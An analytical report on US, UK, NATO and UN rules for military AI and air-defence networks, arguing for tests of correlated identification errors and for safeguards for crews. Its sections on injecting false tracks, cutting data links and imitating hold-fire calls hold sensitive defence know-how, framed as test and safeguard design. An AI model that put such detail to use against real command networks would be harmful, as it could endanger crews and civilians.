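The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers both weapons that choose their own targets and weapons that only suggest targets to an operator, so it applies to air-defence systems such as Patriot and Aegis. The services must test these weapons under realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", and retest after changes. Its list of possible causes of failure includes lost communications, coding errors and decoys, all of which can affect many units at once.

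Senior officials must also approve a weapon that selects targets by itself, before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment. The services still have to test these systems, but senior officials don't have to approve them, even when they are networked and a wrong track can reach many launchers.

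The directive doesn't apply to systems that are not weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it therefore excludes software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets, such as Maven. The Army's NGC2 network would be excluded for the same reason. The directive also doesn't require two sources of an identification to be independent, or testers to measure how often two systems are wrong together. Two batteries could therefore each pass every test and still make all their errors on the same aircraft.

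In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days. The deadline passed in September, and no updated text appears to be public. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* suggests using the update to address AI that plans and advises before anyone aims a weapon. It argues that autonomy may increasingly lie in a network of platforms, which rules about individual weapons would not fit well.

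The memorandum could both reduce and increase correlated errors. It calls for AI models from several suppliers, standard test methods within 120 days and, if Congress funds it, an AI test range. But it also tells agencies to make their AI available for several missions where possible, and to set up joint exchanges of data and models. The Pentagon could therefore buy from five companies and still have most of its commands running one popular model. The memorandum allows the test methods to remain unpublished, so outsiders may not learn whether they check for correlated errors.

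A Pentagon manual from December 2024, DoDM 5000.101, covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems in general, so it can apply to a command network as well as a weapon. Congress also provided for a team that will develop a standard way to assess AI models, in section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways. If the team scores each model separately, the results won't show which models fail together.

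The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the next year's act, finished on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into law, require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind each target, and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could help with shared faults in particular, because false tracks in different places, like those that Patriot units saw in Jordan and Kuwait, look like separate accidents until someone compares the reports.

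British and NATO policies cover more kinds of system but are less specific. The UK's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024, applies to AI throughout defence, including AI in a shared picture. It sets duties for managing risk throughout a system's life but largely leaves the responsible teams to choose what to measure. In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI. The reliability principle calls for well-defined uses and for testing throughout a system's life, which would apply to NATO's version of Maven. None of the six principles addresses independence between systems.

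### The UN decision of November 2026

Countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to develop new rules within two years, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding.

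The expert group's preparatory *Rolling text* (2025) gives some idea of what the rules might contain. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. A network of radars and launchers in automatic mode could meet this definition. The same network falls outside the definition if an officer approves each shot, even if every officer relies on the same wrong track.

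Under one measure in that text, states are to restrict how many engagements a system may carry out on its own, and the area and time in which it may do so. This could limit the damage from a shared fault, but only if the limit on engagements applies to the whole network. If twenty launchers may each fire once, a single false track can still lead to twenty launches.

A later draft, from July 2026, would require identification functions to be adequately predictable and reliable, and call for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supports these provisions in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC also wants to restore a rule, dropped from the text, that would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects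 are military only because of how someone uses them. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. A record of such an object can become wrong without any visible change, which makes it a poor basis for an automatic attack. But the rule would not have applied to the Minab school, because people approved that target.

The existing law of war requires an attacking force to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). This duty is the same whether the information comes from a map, a colleague or a fused picture. But the law doesn't specify a method of verification, and because it is meant to protect civilians, it does little for friendly pilots.

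| Rule or proposal | Does it cover a shared picture? | Does it require independent sources or a measure of joint errors? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Only the parts that belong to a weapon system | No |
| US memorandum, June 2026 | Yes, where the picture uses AI | Several suppliers, but no measure of joint errors |
| US defence act for 2026, section 1533 | The AI models in it | Depends on the assessment framework |
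| Senate committee draft for 2027 | Possibly, as military AI | None reported, but the incident repository could reveal shared faults |
| UK JSP 936 | Yes, where the picture uses AI | No fixed measure |
| NATO principles | Yes, where the picture uses AI | No |
| UN draft texts | Only if the network can fire without a person | No |
| Law of war | Yes, for attacks that could hit civilians | All feasible verification, by any method |

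### Who would run the tests

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new systems work under realistic conditions and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. In May 2025 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the office's staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said some of its functions were redundant and not required by law, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

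The Army, Navy and Air Force still run most tests themselves, but the Pentagon's testing office now has fewer people to question their test plans and results. This is a particular problem for shared faults, which often arise between systems owned by different services or programs. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, while the Senate draft would give the office more to do.

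More staff would not guarantee that the office finds such faults. The cruiser Gettysburg shot down the Super Hornet five months before the cuts, and the fault in its identification software had already reached other ships. The cuts can't explain that failure, but they make it less likely that someone outside the Navy will find the next fault.

*Lessons in Learning* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains why testing systems one by one is not enough. In its fictional example, two attack drones from different manufacturers approach the same vehicle. One classifies it as an enemy tank and the other as a friendly personnel carrier, and jamming prevents them from asking a person. CNAS recommends common simulation tools, live tests of systems that will work together, and standards for how autonomous systems behave towards each other.

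The disagreement in the CNAS example is a problem, but it also shows that one drone is wrong. If both had classified the friendly vehicle as a tank, a test of how well they work together might have counted this as a success. The common simulator could also create shared errors. If every company develops its software against the same simulated tanks, any unrealistic feature of those tanks can cause the same errors in all their products. To catch these, testers would need some real recordings that the developers have never seen.

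### Scoring joint errors

Testers can count joint errors if they keep each system's answers to the same cases. A purchase requirement should limit the rate of joint errors rather than the correlation between the systems' errors, because a supplier could meet a correlation limit by offering a poor second model, which would make the buyer no safer. For example, two recognition systems that are each 98 percent accurate might both be wrong on 0.6 percent of vehicles, fifteen times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Two worse systems that are each wrong on 8 percent of vehicles, with uncorrelated errors, would both be wrong on 0.64 percent.

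To show with 95 percent confidence that joint errors affect fewer than one aircraft in 1,000, testers need to observe about 3,000 aircraft without a joint error. No exercise is likely to provide that many in varied conditions. Testers can instead play recorded radar and video data through each system and use live exercises to see how crews respond. But the recordings contain no examples of aircraft or decoys that nobody has encountered yet.

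### False tracks and broken links

Testers can also insert a false track into an exercise and follow it through the network. They would record how many units display it, how long someone takes to question it, how many crews would have fired, and how long the last display takes to change after someone corrects the track.

Testers could insert a false track at one radar to find out whether the other sensors can correct it, or insert it after the network has fused its data to find out whether crews consult anything outside the fused picture. They could also move every track 2 km to the east to see whether any crew checks the picture against a landmark.

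Testing the network with false messages can be dangerous, as NORAD found in 1979 when simulated data entered its live warning computer. Testers should physically disable the launchers or use a copy of the network. A copy is safer, but it may lack the real network's faults, such as a wrongly configured ship. Testers should also put a hidden mark in every false message so that staff can remove the message, and they have to tell someone in authority outside the exercise about the test.

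Testers can cut links to find out which sources depend on each other. The Truman strike group had at least seven ways to recognise a friendly jet. Testers could disable each in turn and check whether the consoles show the loss. If stopping one program removes three of the seven, those three are not independent. The simulated fratricides in the Army's 2006 Patriot test suggest that testing systems with poor connections finds real problems.

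Tests would need to cover the loss of pairs of sources as well as single ones, because the jet was lost after several safeguards had failed at once. Seven sources form 21 pairs, so testing every single loss and every pair would take 28 trials. This is practical for one ship but soon becomes impractical for larger networks. NGC2 combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), and 40 applications form 780 pairs. Testers would have to start with the parts that all the applications use, such as the data layer, the clock and the map coordinates.

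The Army put NGC2 through what it called a stress test at its desert exercise in July 2026. An officer quoted by the Army said the purpose was to test "decision speed at the operational level, at scale". A network that spreads a false track quickly would also score well on that measure. Scoring the time from error to correction as well would balance the emphasis on speed.

### What the Army's 2025 memo found

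In a security review memo of 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, had already written that the NGC2 prototype had "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance". Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes the memo and reports the Army's reply that it had since reduced the risks. Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) publicized the memo's overall rating.

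Any authorised user of the Army's NGC2 prototype could reach all applications and data, whatever their clearance or task, according to The Defense Post. One outside company's application had 25 serious weaknesses in its code, and three others still under review had more than 200 each. Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'* adds that the prototype did not log users' activity.

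Chiulli was concerned with spies and hackers, but missing logs and unrestricted access also make the picture less reliable. Without a log, staff can't tell who changed a track or which units copied it before the correction. If access is unrestricted, one stolen account could affect far more than one unit's data. Logging changes and restricting access make honest errors easier to trace and limit how far deliberate ones can spread.

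Palantir said the review had found no vulnerabilities in its platform, and Anduril said the memo described an outdated version. The Army's chief information officer, Leo Garciga, said staff had fixed most of the problems within days or weeks. If so, the review succeeded, because it found the faults in a prototype and before a war. But it was a security review, and a network with perfect access controls and a complete log can still show every authorised user the same misidentified aircraft.

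### Testing again after an update

An update can introduce new shared errors even if it improves average accuracy. Suppose the old version of a model misidentifies 100 of 10,000 recorded objects, and the new version misidentifies only 60. If 30 of those 60 are new mistakes, crews will have no experience of them. Testers should therefore run the same recordings through both versions and show crews examples of the new errors before the crews receive the update.

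Directive 3000.09 requires testing after a weapon is changed, to make sure the change hasn't weakened critical safety features. The June memorandum calls for contracts that bar companies from materially modifying an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval, which would prevent unannounced changes to the model behind a shared picture. But approval helps little if the update is poorly tested, and an office could approve one after checking only its average score.

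Staged updates limit how many units a new fault can affect. If one of twenty batteries gets the new version two weeks early, a fault that appears in that time affects only that battery. Staff can also compare the early battery's identifications with those of its neighbours.

CEC makes this harder, because its members need the same processing to produce the same tracks. The Navy could instead run the new version in the background on a few ships, recording its results without showing them to the crews. This takes extra computing power, and an urgent fix might have to go out before the trial ends.

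### Safeguards for crews

A display could show the age and source of each track's position and, separately, of its identity. A radar may have measured an aircraft's position four seconds ago, while the friendly label came from an IFF reply twelve minutes ago, before the aircraft crossed paths with another. Directive 3000.09 calls for data sources that the relevant personnel can understand and audit, but an audit after a shootdown comes too late to help the crew decide. With hundreds of tracks on the screen, the software could show these details only when an operator selects a track or when an identity gets too old.

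Crews also need an alarm when identification equipment malfunctions. The directive requires weapons to give operators "transparent feedback on system status", and the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg didn't have this for IFF. A ship could regularly challenge a friendly aircraft whose position it knows and check that the reply appears on the operator's screen. If the system loses half of all replies, five such checks have a 97 percent chance of finding the fault. Checking only the radio receiver might miss it, because replies could be lost between the receiver and the screen.

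Test replies should be formatted so that a fault could not easily make one look like a real identification. The NORAD test messages behind the false alarms of June 1980 lacked this safeguard. Equipment that fails eleven times a day should also be repaired, because frequent alarms may train crews to ignore them.

Before firing, a crew could ask for confirmation from a source outside the fused picture. If they ask another ship's crew whether they "have" the track, the other crew may say yes because they see it on the data link, as an aircraft carrier's crew apparently did before Vincennes fired on Flight 655. The first crew should instead ask what the other ship's own radar, interrogator or lookouts have detected, which also lets the other crew say that they have no evidence of their own.

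A hold-fire call lets someone who notices an error stop the other units. It needs a radio channel separate from the data network, and crews must respond to it at once, whoever makes it. Units also need to acknowledge the call, because some may miss it. If each of twenty units has an independent 95 percent chance of hearing it, the chance that all of them do is only 36 percent. The caller should give the aircraft's position as well as its track number, since two units may use different numbers for the same aircraft.

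During an attack, an enemy could imitate the call to stop a defence. Authentication makes this harder. The call could also apply to only one track, leaving crews free to fire at other targets, and expire after thirty seconds unless the caller renews it.

Each measure would catch some errors and miss others:

| Measure | Failure it could catch | Failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring joint errors on recordings | Two models that mislabel the same vehicles | Vehicles and decoys missing from the recordings |
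| False track in an exercise | Crews who accept a report because others display it | Types of error that the testers didn't think of |
| Cutting links singly and in pairs | Sources that seem separate but use one program | A working link that carries wrong data |
| Comparing versions before an update | New mistakes, and old ones that return | Mistakes that both versions make |
| Age and provenance on the display | An outdated building record; one report that arrives twice | A new report from a faulty sensor |
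| Alarm for faulty identification equipment | The lost IFF replies on the cruiser Gettysburg | A dead transponder, as the Tornado probably had |
| Confirmation from outside the picture | The false missile track that several Patriot units shared in 2003 | An outside observer who makes the same mistake |
| Hold-fire call | The second missile from the cruiser Gettysburg, if the crew had obeyed | An error that nobody notices in time |

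### Reforms proposed after Minab

Human Rights Watch called for the United States to publish its findings on the school strike and discipline or prosecute those responsible. It also called for Congress to hold a hearing on how US forces distinguish civilians from combatants, including the role of AI. Publishing the findings would help other commands and allies look for the same weakness in their own databases. Human Rights Watch also said that no one should choose a target solely because an AI recommended it. That rule may not have prevented the strike, since both the wrong label and the approval came from people.

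Rosen and Anderson-Samways, who wrote after the war with Iran began, would extend Directive 3000.09 to software that recommends targets. They want a named person to be accountable for each engagement that uses such software, and an operator to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. A named person would have a strong reason to ask how old the evidence is. The repeated reviews are less promising because another review of the same record would add little, as it would have at Minab.

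In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab case supports their view. An approval rule would be more useful if it stated what the reviewer must look at. For a building, the rule could require the reviewer to check an image or another source within a set age limit before seeing the existing label.

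If a rule required planners to check each target's label against a recent image, and each check took fifteen minutes, 1,000 targets would need 250 hours, or about half a working day for a team of fifty. That seems feasible even before a large assault, as long as recent images exist. Planners could then spend longer on the sites where the image and the label conflict. The check would not detect a change of use that is invisible from above, such as an office that has become a clinic. For that, planners would need local sources, public records or the civilian-harm specialists whose numbers the Pentagon has cut.

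### Objections from crews, budgets and allies

Officers who defend against missiles object that a check can use up the time they need to survive. Whether it does depends on the speed and distance of the incoming object. Suppose a battery detects an object at 60 km and has to fire before it comes within 20 km. If it is an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second, the crew has 160 seconds, enough for a 45-second call to another unit. A missile flying at 1,000 metres per second would cover the same distance in 40 seconds, before the crew could finish the call.

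A sensible rule would require outside confirmation only when there is time for it. The software should calculate that time from the object's measured speed and distance, not its label, because an aircraft wrongly labelled as a missile would otherwise lose the protection of the check. This doesn't help when the measurements themselves are false, as they may have been for the phantom missile track of 2003. Crews with very little time need the checks done earlier, through equipment tests, tighter criteria and a reliable list of friendly aircraft in the area.

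Cost is a fair objection to live exercises, which use fuel, flying hours and the time of trained crews, but a much weaker one to joint scoring. Armed forces already have to test each model, and if they run all the models on the same recordings and keep the individual answers, counting joint errors adds almost no expense. The main expense is a good set of correctly labeled recordings. The Navy spent more than $55 million on Aegis faults after the loss of one Super Hornet, so even an expensive test could pay for itself.

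An enemy can also learn from test results which decoys work, so there is good reason to keep the details classified. Crews don't need the full report, but they do need to be taught how the system can fail, which the Army didn't do for its Patriot operators before 2003. They need to know, for example, that a descending aircraft without IFF can look like an anti-radiation missile. Congress can receive the full results in secret, and the public can at least learn whether the Pentagon measured joint errors.

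Allies may refuse to share their models or training data, but their joint errors can still be calculated from each country's answers to a common test. A NATO laboratory could hold the test images, run each country's sealed software on them and give members only the rate of joint errors. Countries might still hesitate to contribute images that reveal what they know about Russian or Chinese equipment, so the test could lack images of the rare vehicles on which shared mistakes are most likely.

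Differences over law are harder to settle. Turkey, a NATO member, stated for the record at a United Nations meeting that the expert group's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant human control of a weapon. It also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty. Other allies may set stricter limits on when their crews can fire. A coalition can still agree on practical matters such as how to report an IFF fault, what counts as an outside source, and which words order every unit to stop firing. Some differences may even be useful. If one ally's rules require its crews to check an aircraft with their own sensors before accepting a hostile label, those crews may notice an error that the others have accepted.
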